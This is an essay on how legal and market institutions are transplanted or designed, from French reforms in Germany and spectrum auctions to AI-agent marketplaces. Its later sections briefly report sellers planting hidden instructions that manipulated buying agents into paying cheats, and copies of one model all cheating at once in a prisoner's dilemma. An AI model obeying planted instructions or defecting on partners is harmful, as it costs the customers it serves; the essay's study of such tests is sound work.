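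The study covers 19 German territories, eight of which France had controlled for three to 19 years. There are no good income figures for the period, so it uses the share of people living in towns with more than 5,000 inhabitants instead. The averages below cover the 13 territories west of the river Elbe, which are the most comparable.

| Year | Urban share, occupied | Urban share, not occupied |
|---|---|---|
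| 1750 | 8.1 percent | 7.7 percent |
| 1800 | 11.8 percent | 8.5 percent |
| 1850 | 15.0 percent | 12.4 percent |
| 1900 | 43.6 percent | 35.6 percent |

In the main estimate, each year of French control added 0.63 percentage points to the urban share of the population in 1900, or about 12 points for a territory that France held for 19 years. The standard error is 0.41, so the estimate for 1900 alone could easily be due to chance.

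Acemoglu and colleagues also built an index that averages the number of years four reforms had been in force. By 1850 Brunswick had had a civil code for 6 years in total, a ban on serfdom for 26, land reform for 25 and free entry to the crafts for 7, so its index was (6 + 26 + 25 + 7)/4 = 16. They used only the part of each territory's index that French occupation could explain, to avoid counting reforms that growing areas had chosen for themselves. Each extra point on the index was associated with an urban share 0.29 percentage points higher.

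They are fairly cautious about these results, finding no sign of harm from the reforms but clear benefits only in some versions of the analysis. In an earlier draft with the same title, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009) wrote more boldly that the evidence gave no support to the view that evolved institutions are inherently superior to designed ones.

Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, reject the whole argument. They say that Acemoglu and colleagues got 31 of the reform dates wrong, and that serfdom had practically ended before the French came. In Westphalia, for example, Acemoglu and colleagues treat the civil code as lapsing in 1815 and returning only in 1900. Kopsidis and Bromley reply that Prussia, Westphalia's new ruler, never restored the old legal order. With their dates, the average index in 1850 is 32.8 for occupied territories,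 28.5 for the others west of the Elbe, and 32.0 for those further east, which leaves very little difference for French rule to explain.

Kopsidis and Bromley also doubt that a few years of occupation could have changed people's habits. In 1811, after peasant riots, the French-run Grand Duchy of Berg tried to abolish landlords' commercial privileges, but the decree failed because local authorities and landlords ignored it. However, Kopsidis and Bromley overstate how brief French rule was. They say that only 5 percent of the population lived under it for more than six years, but the population figures in their table give 14 percent.

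Kopsidis and Bromley attribute Germany's growth to coal instead. As a check, Acemoglu and colleagues had left out the coal-rich Ruhr and still found an effect of 0.55 points per year of occupation, but the Rhineland, which France held longest, also had a lot of coal. Kopsidis and Bromley's own model isn't conclusive either, because it explains the growth of towns partly by how many people worked in industry and farming, which is nearly the outcome being explained.

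Later research used much more detailed data from Prussia. *Institutional Transplant and Cultural Proximity* (Lecce and Ogliari, 2019) found that French reforms led to better long-term results in counties whose religion was closer to that of France. *Can Institutional Transplants Work?* (Edwards, 2021) reanalysed the same 447 counties. France had controlled 238 of them, and 204 of these were in the west, which already had weaker landlords and more industry. After accounting for such regional differences, Edwards found no benefit from French rule and no effect of religion.

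Acemoglu and colleagues had allowed for how far east each territory lay, and their estimate rose. But that test covered only 13 territories, so the county data are more convincing. The German studies give little support to Hayek's 1960 claim that designed law is bound to do worse, but they also don't show that designed law made Germany richer.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that radical reform may last because it weakens the people who would reverse it. A new elite in the Rhineland had done well under the French civil and commercial codes, and after 1815 it fought successfully to keep them.

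### Japan, Russia and Dubai

Japan's government wanted Western law mainly for diplomatic reasons. Under treaties from the 1850s, Westerners in Japan answered to their own consuls instead of Japanese courts, and their governments wouldn't give up this privilege until Japan had a legal system they recognised. Officials began translating the French codes around 1870. In 1875 the government told judges to follow custom where there was no written law, and reason where there was no custom. Judges often took "reason" to mean what they knew of Western law, so they had years of practice with Western ideas before the codes took effect.

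Japan's first attempt at a full set of codes failed. A French adviser, Gustave Boissonade, drafted most of a civil code, and a German, Hermann Roesler, drafted a commercial one. The government issued both in 1890. Critics complained that they ignored Japanese customs, especially in family matters, and in 1892 parliament postponed them. Three Japanese law professors then rewrote the civil code, relying more on German law, and it came fully into force in 1898. A new commercial code followed in 1899, the year the consuls lost their powers. John Henry Wigmore, an American who had taught law in Tokyo, thought the new codes were "not in conflict with existing custom". Berkowitz and colleagues treat Japan as a model of careful borrowing, but the process took about thirty years.

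Russia moved much faster in the 1990s. The American law professors Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman helped draft its company law, which took effect in 1996. They knew that Russian courts were weak, so they tried to make the law "self-enforcing". For example, its voting rules were supposed to help small shareholders win seats on a company's board, so that they could protect themselves without suing. But managers and controlling owners rigged votes and moved profits into other companies they owned. In 2000 Black and Kraakman published an article with Anna Tarassova on what had gone wrong. Their design had reduced the need for judges, but it still needed someone to stop insiders from breaking the voting rules.

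Russia's new commercial law worked much sooner for ordinary business debts than for shareholders' rights. Kathryn Hendley, Peter Murrell and Randi Ryterman surveyed 328 Russian firms in 1997 and found that they used the commercial courts more than private enforcers such as criminal gangs. Debts were easier for the courts to handle because many of the judges had settled disputes between state enterprises in Soviet times and were familiar with unpaid bills, but not with shareholders' rights.

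Boettke and colleagues compare Russia with Poland, where the communists had tolerated some private firms and people had learned to do business with one another. Poland's economy grew by 5 to 6 percent a year from 1992 to 2000, while Russia's shrank by 40 percent between 1991 and 1998. This experience probably helped Poland, but the two countries differed in many other ways, including how they privatised state property.

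Dubai had an easier task because it needed law for a business district, not a whole country. In 2004 the United Arab Emirates changed its constitution so that financial zones could have their own commercial law. Dubai then set up courts for its new International Financial Centre. They work in English and draw heavily on English law. Their first chief justice was Anthony Evans, a retired English appeal judge. The courts heard few cases in the early years. Since 2011, businesses with no connection to the centre have also been able to choose them. Creating a commercial court that businesses used routinely took roughly a decade from the centre's announcement in 2002.

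| | Japan's codes | Russia's company law | Dubai's financial courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time taken** | about 30 years | in force by 1996, still unreliable in 2000 | about 10 years |
| **Local demand** | strong from the government, which wanted new treaties | weak among the insiders who ran companies | strong among international banks and law firms |
| **Adaptation** | parliament postponed the first codes and professors rewrote them | designed for weak courts | little needed, because users knew English law |
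| **Trained judges** | two decades of practice before the codes | few with experience of shareholder disputes | experienced judges, many from abroad |
| **Enforcement** | national courts | weak against powerful insiders | Dubai's ordinary courts help to seize assets outside the centre |

Dubai did little to adapt its law, yet the centre's courts succeeded. Berkowitz and colleagues' theory can explain this, because the banks and judges, like British settlers in Australia, brought their knowledge of the law with them. In terms of the earlier example, the courts started well above the 20 percent threshold. But they still relied on Dubai's older, ordinary courts, because only those can seize property outside the centre, where most debtors keep theirs.

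### Contracts that no person has read

The owners of AI agents are more like the banks in Dubai than the merchants of Meiji Japan, because they and the companies they buy from are already subject to contract law. The main legal question is whether that law still applies when no person has looked at a deal.

In 1999, when shops had only just begun selling online, American lawyers drafted rules for contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute by the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for the states to adopt. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or what terms they agreed to. The drafters treated the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. In an official comment, they foresaw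 that artificial intelligence might one day make programs truly autonomous, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, though Illinois did so only in 2021, 22 years after the drafters finished. A federal law from 2000 has some of the same provisions. The Act has lasted partly because it doesn't prescribe any technology. Utah's 1995 statute, by contrast, was built around one system of digital certificates. Hardly anyone used the system, and the state repealed the statute in 2006.

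The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, just before companies began releasing AI agents that could shop. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

| Question | US Act of 1999 | UNCITRAL model law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Can programs make a contract that no person reviews? | yes | yes |
| Who has to keep it? | the person whose act it was, normally the program's user | whoever the parties agreed on, or else the person using the system |
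| What if a program does something unexpected? | a person who slips up when dealing with a program can sometimes cancel; otherwise mostly the ordinary law of mistake | the other side can't rely on it if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side should have known that |
| Can the user recover the loss from the developer? | left to other law | left to other law |

Suppose someone who wants 10 jackets types 100, and the shop's program has no confirmation step. Under the US Act, the buyer can cancel by telling the shop promptly and returning the jackets unused. If the buyer's agent changes 10 to 100, this rule probably doesn't help, because the person made no error. The buyer would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is less generous. The UNCITRAL rule might help, since a shop should suspect that a household doesn't want 100 jackets. It wouldn't help the fan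 mentioned earlier, whose agent bought a Sunday ticket, because the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

It is harder to say what a party "should have known" when both sides are programs. Singapore's courts faced this problem after a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, in April 2017. The fault left hardly any offers on the market except those from a trading firm called B2C2, whose program had priced ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market price. Other customers' accounts automatically bought 309 ether from B2C2 at that price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

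Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known that the buyers were making a mistake. The programs knew nothing, so the Court of Appeal asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the code. He had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a precaution in case the program ran short of market data, and hadn't expected to exploit anyone's mistake. B2C2 won, although one of the five judges disagreed.

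This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody at the company sets each price when a language model does the bargaining. A court could examine the owner's instructions or any reasoning the model wrote down, or it could ask what a sensible trader would have noticed. The last test seems best, because owners couldn't escape responsibility by giving vague instructions. But courts in different countries may choose different tests until higher courts or legislatures settle the question.

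### Whether human law is fast enough

There is a good case for applying existing law to AI agents. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal didn't need a new statute because existing law already covered careless statements. Existing law also covers fraud, bankruptcy and many other problems that the designers of a new system might overlook until something went wrong.

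The argument against relying on case-by-case rulings is that they are slow. The Court of Appeal decided the Quoine case in February 2020, 34 months after the trades. An agent that makes one deal a minute would make about 1.5 million deals in that time. Even the small claim against Air Canada was decided more than a year after the customer's conversation with the chatbot.

But courts don't have to keep up with every deal, because one judgment can guide millions of later contracts, most of which never lead to a dispute. Once a higher court has settled a question, companies can rewrite their terms and update their agents within days. This could remove one of North's obstacles, the slow change of habits, which may take a nation a generation. The companies' customers and the judges would still need time to adjust. Nobody yet knows whether agents would reliably follow the new instructions, or what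 norms they might form among themselves.

Slow legal proceedings are a bigger problem in disputes too small for a lawsuit and in failures that spread before anyone can react. A judge can sometimes freeze a defendant's bank account within a day, but an agent could empty it in seconds. These cases need faster protections that work without a judge, such as spending limits and deposits. A court can review what happened and correct it later.

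Legislatures could help by making it easier to enforce the results of quick private hearings. Under a 1958 treaty, more than 170 countries already enforce arbitrators' decisions from abroad, so people setting up a new system for agents wouldn't have to negotiate with each country separately. But French law, for one, requires an arbitrator to be human. The American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes in November 2025, with a human arbitrator reviewing each decision. Human review is reasonable for a building contract, but too expensive for a five-dollar order. Legislatures could quickly change the rule that arbitrators must be human, but they would first need good evidence that an AI arbitrator makes few enough mistakes.

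## Market rules built by testing and revision

Legislatures can copy commercial codes from abroad, but there may be none for a new kind of market. Since the 1990s, economists have written rules for auctions, job markets and electricity markets, tested them, and fixed them when they failed. They call this market design.

### Hayek's argument and the engineers' reply

Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known reason to doubt that anyone can design a market well. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each understand their own circumstances. A shipper, for example, may know about a half-empty freighter. No planner could gather all such facts before they changed, but prices let people respond to them. If a tin mine closes, tin gets more expensive and buyers use less of it, even though few of them have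 heard of the mine.

Hayek later made a similar argument about rules. Customs and case law developed through many disputes, and people often follow them without being able to say what problems they prevent. A designer who replaces them may therefore bring those problems back.

Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, compares market design with building bridges. A simple physical model, in which gravity is the only force and beams never bend, explains the basic idea of a bridge. An engineer must also allow for wind, water and soil, and often tests models because the equations are too hard to solve. Roth uses game theory for a market's basic design, experiments and computer simulations for what the theory leaves out, and early experience to correct the remaining problems. He thinks this care is often necessary because not all markets grow without help.

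A good reply to Hayek's argument about prices is that the designer of an auction doesn't need to know what the goods are worth, because the bidding reveals it. Before the first US auctions of radio spectrum, one government office expected them to raise between $1.3 billion and $5.7 billion and another expected $12.6 billion, according to *Auctioning the Airwaves*. The auctions could go ahead without anyone settling which estimate was right.

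The argument about rules is harder to answer because designers can test a rule only against problems they have thought of. Other problems appear after the market opens, and how much harm they do depends partly on how quickly someone can change the rules.

### The US spectrum auctions

For most of the twentieth century, the US government gave radio licences away. Companies argued at hearings, sometimes for years, over who would put a licence to the best use. In 1982 Congress allowed lotteries instead. Hundreds of thousands of applications arrived, many from speculators who planned to resell any licence they won. In August 1993 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves, to start auctioning licences by July 1994.

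The FCC had never run an auction. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, recalls that Evan Kwerel, the FCC economist in charge, drafted a complicated first proposal, and that the startled phone companies hired academics to respond. Milgrom himself, who had earlier helped to write the law merchant model, proposed one set of rules with Robert Wilson, and Preston McAfee proposed a similar one. On March 8, 1994, the FCC chose their "simultaneous ascending auction", according to Stanford University News Service's *FCC to try novel auction for selling personal communication licenses*. It works like this:

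1. The FCC puts all the licences up for sale at once. Each company pays a deposit, which determines how many licences it may bid for.
2. In each round, companies submit sealed bids for any of the licences they want.
3. The FCC publishes the highest bid on each licence and sets the next minimum bid, typically 5 or 10 percent higher.
4. A company that has lost its lead on one licence can raise its bid or switch to a cheaper licence.
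5. A company that bids for too few licences loses the right to bid for more later. This "activity rule" stops companies from waiting to see what the others do.
6. A company that withdraws a leading bid pays the difference if the licence then sells for less.
7. Bidding closes on all the licences together, after a round with no new bids. The winners pay what they bid.

The activity rule can get stricter as the sale goes on. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* describes a version in which companies have to use at least 50 percent of their bidding allowance in the first stage, 80 percent in the second and all of it in the third.

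Suppose the FCC is selling two equally good licences for San Francisco, and three companies want one each. A licence is worth $50 million to company A, $40 million to B and $30 million to C. Whenever one licence is cheaper, the company without a leading bid bids on that one, so the two prices rise together. C gives up at about $30 million, and A and B each pay roughly that much. The licences go to the companies that value them most, although the FCC knew none of these values.

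Open bidding also reduces the "winner's curse". Nobody knows exactly what a licence for a new technology will earn, and the company with the highest estimate has probably guessed too high. In a sealed auction, careful companies would bid well below their estimates to protect themselves. When they can watch rivals bid, they can check their estimates against the other bids. But no auction can prevent every bad guess. Roth mentions a paging licence that sold for $80 million in 1994, $20 million in 1999 and $3.6 million in 2001.

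The designers also learned from other countries' mistakes. In Australia, one bidder made a series of bids for two satellite-television licences, then withdrew its highest bids one after another and got both licences at a fraction of the original price. The FCC's withdrawal penalty prevents this trick.

Plott (1997), in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, explains that economists used laboratory auctions to test broad rules, develop the software and help manage the FCC's first sales. The FCC later hired 21 high-school students to try to break its new bidding software. They earned $15 an hour, and the FCC paid $50 for each of about ten improvements, according to RCR Wireless' *High-school students test auction software*.

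The first sale took place in late July 1994, less than a year after Congress passed the law. Milgrom (2020) says in his Nobel lecture, *Auction Research Evolving*, that the auction was designed "in mere months". It helped that nobody at the FCC had an old method to defend. The public comments also gave the designers some of the scattered knowledge that Hayek thought they would lack, though the companies that commented had their own interests. MCI, for example, lobbied for a single nationwide licence, knowing that the rules would bar several of its largest rivals from bidding for it.

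### How bidders found the gaps

Companies soon used the rules in ways the FCC hadn't intended. Some sent messages in the last three digits of their bids. A bid ending in 378, for instance, could warn a rival to stay away from licence 378. In 1997 the FCC stopped this by allowing only bids in preset steps. According to Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design*, a blog post on a review by David Porter and Vernon Smith, strategic bidding that surprised the FCC had already appeared in laboratory experiments, but those findings weren't built into the rules in time.

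Preset bid increments don't prevent all signaling. Klemperer (2002) describes a 1999 German auction of ten spectrum blocks in which each new bid had to be at least 10 percent higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Adding 10 percent to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20, so its rival T-Mobil could read the bids as an offer for each company to take five blocks at 20 million. T-Mobil took five at that price, and the auction ended after two rounds.

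The FCC's most expensive mistake was letting small companies pay in instalments in one auction, where all the major bidders defaulted and declared bankruptcy. The FCC dropped the instalment plans, but it was still in court over some of the licences in 2003, when the Supreme Court ruled that it couldn't cancel a bankrupt company's licences just because the company had missed payments.

Some companies also needed several licences together. Suppose two neighbouring licences are worth $100 million each to a company that wins both, but only $50 million if it wins just one. If it bids $80 million for each and wins only one, it loses $30 million. Letting companies bid for packages of licences would solve this, but 20 licences can form more than a million packages. In laboratory tests, package auctions stayed efficient as the extra value of holding licences together grew, while the standard auction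 became less efficient, but package auctions took many more rounds. The FCC (2007) commissioned further experiments, with seven bidders and 18 licences, and first used package bids in 2008, although economists had been discussing the idea since before the 1994 auction.

Fairly counted, this institution took at least seven years to develop, from New Zealand's spectrum auctions in 1990 to 1997, when the FCC dealt with the coded bids. That is still fast, but much longer than the eleven months people usually celebrate.

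### Matching doctors with hospitals

American hospitals began offering internships to new doctors around 1900. Hospitals competed for good students by hiring earlier than their rivals, and by the 1940s they were hiring two years before graduation, when they knew little about how good a student would be. In 1945 medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts and references until a set date. That stopped the early hiring, but students then held on to one offer while they waited for a better one and had to decide in a rush, and some broke their promises.

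After several more failed changes, the profession set up a national clearinghouse based on regional schemes in Philadelphia and Boston. Students and hospitals ranked each other after interviews, and an algorithm matched them. The organisers soon replaced the first algorithm because it gave people bad incentives. The second, in use from 1951, filled more than 95 percent of positions into the 1970s. The Philadelphia scheme existed in 1935, so at least 16 years passed between the first known attempt and a national system that worked.

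The method is now called deferred acceptance. In the version where doctors apply, it has four steps:

1. Each doctor applies to her first choice.
2. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected doctor applies to her next choice. Hospitals compare the new applicants with those they are holding, and may now reject someone they kept earlier.
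4. When there are no more applications, the provisional choices become final.

The result is "stable", which means that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they got, so no pair has a reason to make a private deal. If a doctor prefers another hospital, she has already applied there, and it chose people it liked better. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the mathematics in 1962, and Roth showed in 1984 that the clearinghouse had been using an equivalent method, with hospitals making the offers, since 1951. The people running this market found a good rule before the theorists did, which supports Hayek's respect for practical knowledge, but they also wrote the rule down deliberately and tested it.

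British regions tried several different algorithms for the same purpose, and Roth compares how they fared.

| Scheme | Stable matches? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (1969), Cardiff | yes | yes |
| Edinburgh (1967), Birmingham, Newcastle, Sheffield | no | no |
| Cambridge, London Hospital | no | yes |

Newcastle's scheme multiplied the hospital's ranking of a doctor by the doctor's ranking of the hospital and gave priority to the pairs with the lowest product. If a hospital and a doctor rank each other fourth, their product is 16. If the hospital's fifteenth choice ranks it first, that product is 15, so the hospital gets its fifteenth choice. If its fourth choice also ends up somewhere worse, both would have done better to agree privately before the match.

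The regions differed in other ways, so John Kagel and Roth compared the algorithms in a laboratory. Each market had six "employers" and six "workers", who earned $4 to $16 for a match but lost $1 or $2 if they made it early. After ten markets without a clearinghouse, the participants played 15 more with either the Edinburgh algorithm of 1969 or the Newcastle one. By the last five markets, early matching had fallen with the Edinburgh algorithm but not with Newcastle's. Only the algorithm differed, so this is good evidence that stability matters.

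The algorithm used in Cambridge and at the London Hospital did no better than Newcastle's in a later experiment. The Cambridge and London Hospital schemes were the smallest, and each placed the graduates of one medical school in its own teaching hospitals. People there probably had other reasons to cooperate, which would explain how a poor design survived.

The American system needed repairs too. Married couples began to leave it in the 1970s because it found a job for one partner first and then looked for something nearby for the other. Later it let couples rank pairs of jobs. In 1995, amid wider complaints that the system didn't serve students' interests, the clearinghouse hired Roth to redesign it. A stable match isn't guaranteed to exist when the market includes couples, so he tested new algorithms on lists from earlier years and found a stable match every time. The tests also showed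 that the choice of whether doctors or hospitals made the offers affected only about 20 of more than 20,000 applicants a year. This defused an argument that many had expected to be bitter, and the clearinghouse has used the new algorithm since 1998.

### Failures in New Zealand and California

New Zealand's 1990 spectrum auctions used a second-price rule, on the advice of the consulting firm NERA. Under this rule, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Theory strongly supports the rule for a single item, because a bidder can't gain by bidding less than the item is worth to him. His bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays.

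But New Zealand was selling several nearly identical television licences in separate sealed auctions. In the San Francisco example, A and B might both bid for the first licence while C bids alone for the second. A would then pay $40 million, and C would get a licence for nothing even though B valued it more.

The bids suggest that bidders were similarly confused. The national betting agency bid NZ$401,000 for each of six licences and won one, for NZ$100,000. Another company wanted only one licence and paid NZ$200,000. The winning bids for seven licences totalled NZ$9.4 million, but the winners paid only NZ$2.3 million. In one extreme case elsewhere, a company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. The consultants had forecast total revenue of NZ$250 million, but the government got NZ$36 million.

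After four sales, the embarrassed government began making winners pay their own bids. This change hid the winners' profits from the public, but bidders still had to guess which licence to bid for. Milgrom points out that the government could have sold the identical licences together, with every winner paying the highest losing bid. In the example, A and B would each have paid $30 million. The designers used a theory that worked for a single item and overlooked how the licences were related. Spectrum auctions had no good solution to the guessing problem until the FCC's design four years later.

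California's mistake did far more damage. Under a 1996 law, the state opened a wholesale electricity market in spring 1998. Its three big private utilities had to buy most of their power there day by day, while the state froze the prices they could charge customers. Legislators expected wholesale power to stay cheap. But in 2000, dry weather reduced hydroelectric power, natural gas became more expensive and demand grew. Wholesale prices rose from about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1999 to more than 30 cents in December 2000.

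The utilities now lost money on every unit they sold, and most customers had no reason to use less. Roth calls the combination of free wholesale prices and regulated retail prices an "unworkable hybrid". The state had rolling blackouts in early 2001, and its largest utility, PG&E, filed for bankruptcy that April.

The designers had also underestimated the power of sellers when supplies are tight. Suppose customers need 100 units of power whatever the price, and power stations can produce 105 in total. A company that owns 10 of those units can charge as much as it likes, because the others can supply only 95. Some traders cheated as well. Enron collected payments for relieving congestion on power lines without relieving any, and it sent power out of California and back to avoid a price cap that applied only inside the state.

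Federal regulators didn't limit electricity prices across the western states until June 2001, about a year after prices rose sharply. A redesigned market opened in 2009. Yet Roth says that the doctors' match, the spectrum auctions and the electricity market each took only about a year to design, so speed alone doesn't explain the failure. Economists designed only parts of California's market, while politicians and regulators kept control of the rest. The FCC could also change its rules between auctions, and the doctors' clearinghouse had a year between matches. An electricity market has to work every hour, so California couldn't shut its market down to fix it.

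### Testing rules on AI traders

Kagel and Roth needed a dozen paid volunteers for every laboratory market. With AI agents, a researcher can run hundreds of simulated traders, change one rule and run them again. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built for this purpose and published for others to use.

In the larger version, 100 AI agents shop for customers and 300 others sell for restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The buying agent searches a directory, writes to restaurants, receives offers and pays for one. If everything matches the request, the customer gains twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. If anything is missing, the customer loses the price paid. For example, if the average price is $20 and the agent pays $18,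 the customer gains $22 from a correct order and loses $18 from a wrong one.

When each agent received the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, though models such as GPT-5 still beat the strategy of buying the cheapest matching food without checking the other requirements. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

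The agents' worst habit was accepting the first offer. Across the models, the first offer won between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and the third almost never did. Bansal and colleagues say that this gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the smallest they report, with GPT-4.1, was 4.5-fold. Sellers in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by improving their food or cutting their prices.

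To stop agents favouring whichever offer they read first, a marketplace could hold back all offers for ten seconds and then show them together in random order. It could test this in the simulation before any real customer lost money, and try something else if it didn't work. The FCC, by contrast, had to learn about coded bids from real auctions.

AI agents could also make old market designs practical in more markets. Deferred acceptance requires people to rank their options, and few would be willing to rank thousands of jobs. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which online workers described the tasks they liked and a language model ranked tasks for them. The model ranked large sets of tasks more accurately than people ranked smaller ones.

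Longer lists would change the algorithm's results. Most doctors rank fewer than 15 hospitals, and Roth's simulations suggest that these short lists are why it hardly matters which side makes the offers. When 500 simulated employers and 500 workers with unrelated tastes each ranked everyone on the other side, more than 90 percent of the workers got different jobs depending on who made the offers. Anyone who copied the doctors' algorithm for an agent marketplace with longer lists would have to decide which side to favour.

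### What simulated markets miss

Test results from today's models may not hold for the next ones. Bansal and colleagues let some sellers advertise with fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to the buying agent. GPT-4o was easy to manipulate, while the newer GPT-4.1 mostly resisted. The open model Qwen3-14B rarely managed to pay anyone, but a smaller and more recent model from the same family did, and it often paid sellers who cheated. All of these models are now more than a year old. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that safeguards for agent markets have to allow for new behaviour in newly released systems. The people who designed the doctors' match didn't have this problem, because each year's graduates behave much like the previous year's.

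A marketplace could repeat its tests whenever a widely used model changes. The repeat tests should be fairly cheap, but they won't cover models that traders keep private or agents that learn as they trade. The agents in Microsoft's market didn't learn from earlier deals. Real sellers would soon notice that fast replies win deals, and some would start sending offers before checking whether they could deliver.

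Simulations are also limited because nobody in them is trying to get rich. Researchers wrote the fake advertisements themselves, so they tested only the tricks they had thought of. Rare frauds are also easy to miss. If a trick works in one deal in 10,000, five runs with 100 customers each have about a 5 percent chance of showing it. More runs would help, but only if some simulated seller tries the trick.

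Developers could reward AI agents for finding loopholes, much as the FCC paid students to find faults. This is probably the best use of simulated traders, because they can try far more strategies than the students could. But a simulation can't reveal moves that depend on something it leaves out, and several of the worst surprises in real markets involved something outside the rules under test. Spectrum bidders went to bankruptcy court, for example, and Enron used the power lines of neighbouring states.

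A marketplace could therefore follow its simulations with a trial that uses real money but sets a low limit on how much each agent can lose. A low limit keeps away the most ambitious cheats, however, so the trial doesn't test the rules against them. If a fraud costs $1,000 to prepare and each agent can lose at most $50, the cheat needs more than 20 victims to make a profit. If the limit rises to $5,000, one victim can be enough. Each increase is a new test of the rules, so the marketplace should be ready to lower the limit again.

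## Rules that AI agents form among themselves

AI agents might work out rules among themselves, as merchants did, instead of following rules written by market designers. The argument that they could do this in days rather than centuries rests mostly on how many deals they can make. If a medieval merchant made 20 deals a year, he and his successors had 2,000 chances in a century to learn what worked. An agent that makes one deal a minute has as many chances in less than a day and a half.

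Some things take time to learn however fast an agent trades, such as whether a borrower will repay a six-month loan. But agents complete many of their deals in seconds, so the argument is worth testing properly.

### What evolution needs

Rules evolve if agents try different ones (variation), some rules last longer than others (selection), and newcomers adopt the ones that last (transmission). Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes built all three into an experiment in 2024. Language-model agents decided how much to give one another, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The agents with the most resources at the end of each generation survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while those running on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not.

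In that experiment, the researchers decided who survived and what newcomers could read. In a real market, nobody arranges this.

| What evolution needs | Where agents get it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | randomness in a model's output; different instructions, memories and models | copies of one model often make the same choice |
| Selection | agents repeat what worked, and owners keep the agents that earn most | what earns most for one owner may harm everyone else |
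| Transmission | notes, messages and copied instructions | a new model may respond differently to the same notes |

Lack of variation is a problem because a group can't discover a better rule if no member tries anything different. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 copies of the same model started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on one strategy and then all cheated at once. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

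### How agents agree on a letter

The easiest kind of rule to evolve is a convention, such as driving on the right, which everyone gains by following as long as the others do. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether agents could form a convention without central direction.

The researchers usually put 24 agents in a group, all running on the same model, and repeatedly paired two at random. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its own last five games, but its instructions mentioned only one other player, not the larger group.

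Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, while those on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds. In a test with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter 99.4 percent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a failure. A letter that got slightly ahead produced more matches, so more agents kept it.

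The agents developed a bias toward one letter as they played. When the options were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. By its third game, it picked M 56.3 percent of the time, because agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 percent of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Testing the agents individually before they had played would have missed this bias.

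Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival letter. Each agent gained 100 when its letter matched its partner's and lost 50 when it didn't, so an agent that knew what the whole group was using would abandon the established letter only when fewer than half still used it. But the agents saw only a few recent games, and the share of always-rival agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent with Llama 2. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 percent.

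These models are all more than two years old, so the exact thresholds are weak evidence about today's agents. The range is still a cause for concern, because someone who can create agents cheaply could add enough of them to change a group's convention.

Agents in a market could use conventions to settle how to write a delivery date or how long a price offer stays open. But conventions are easy to keep because no agent gains by breaking them. In the letter game, an agent that leaves a universal convention loses 150 points. In the trading game from earlier sections, however, a trader gains α − 1 by cheating an honest partner.

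### Norms against cheating

A norm that restrains cheating has to hold even though each agent would gain by breaking it. Researchers often study such norms with a public goods game. Suppose four players have ten tokens each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. Each token contributed returns half a token to every player, including the one who contributed it. Each player therefore does best by keeping every token, even though the group does best if everyone contributes everything.

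People often solve this problem by punishing those who contribute too little. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's finding that this punishment keeps contributions up. It also cites a later experiment in which people chose to move to groups that had such punishment.

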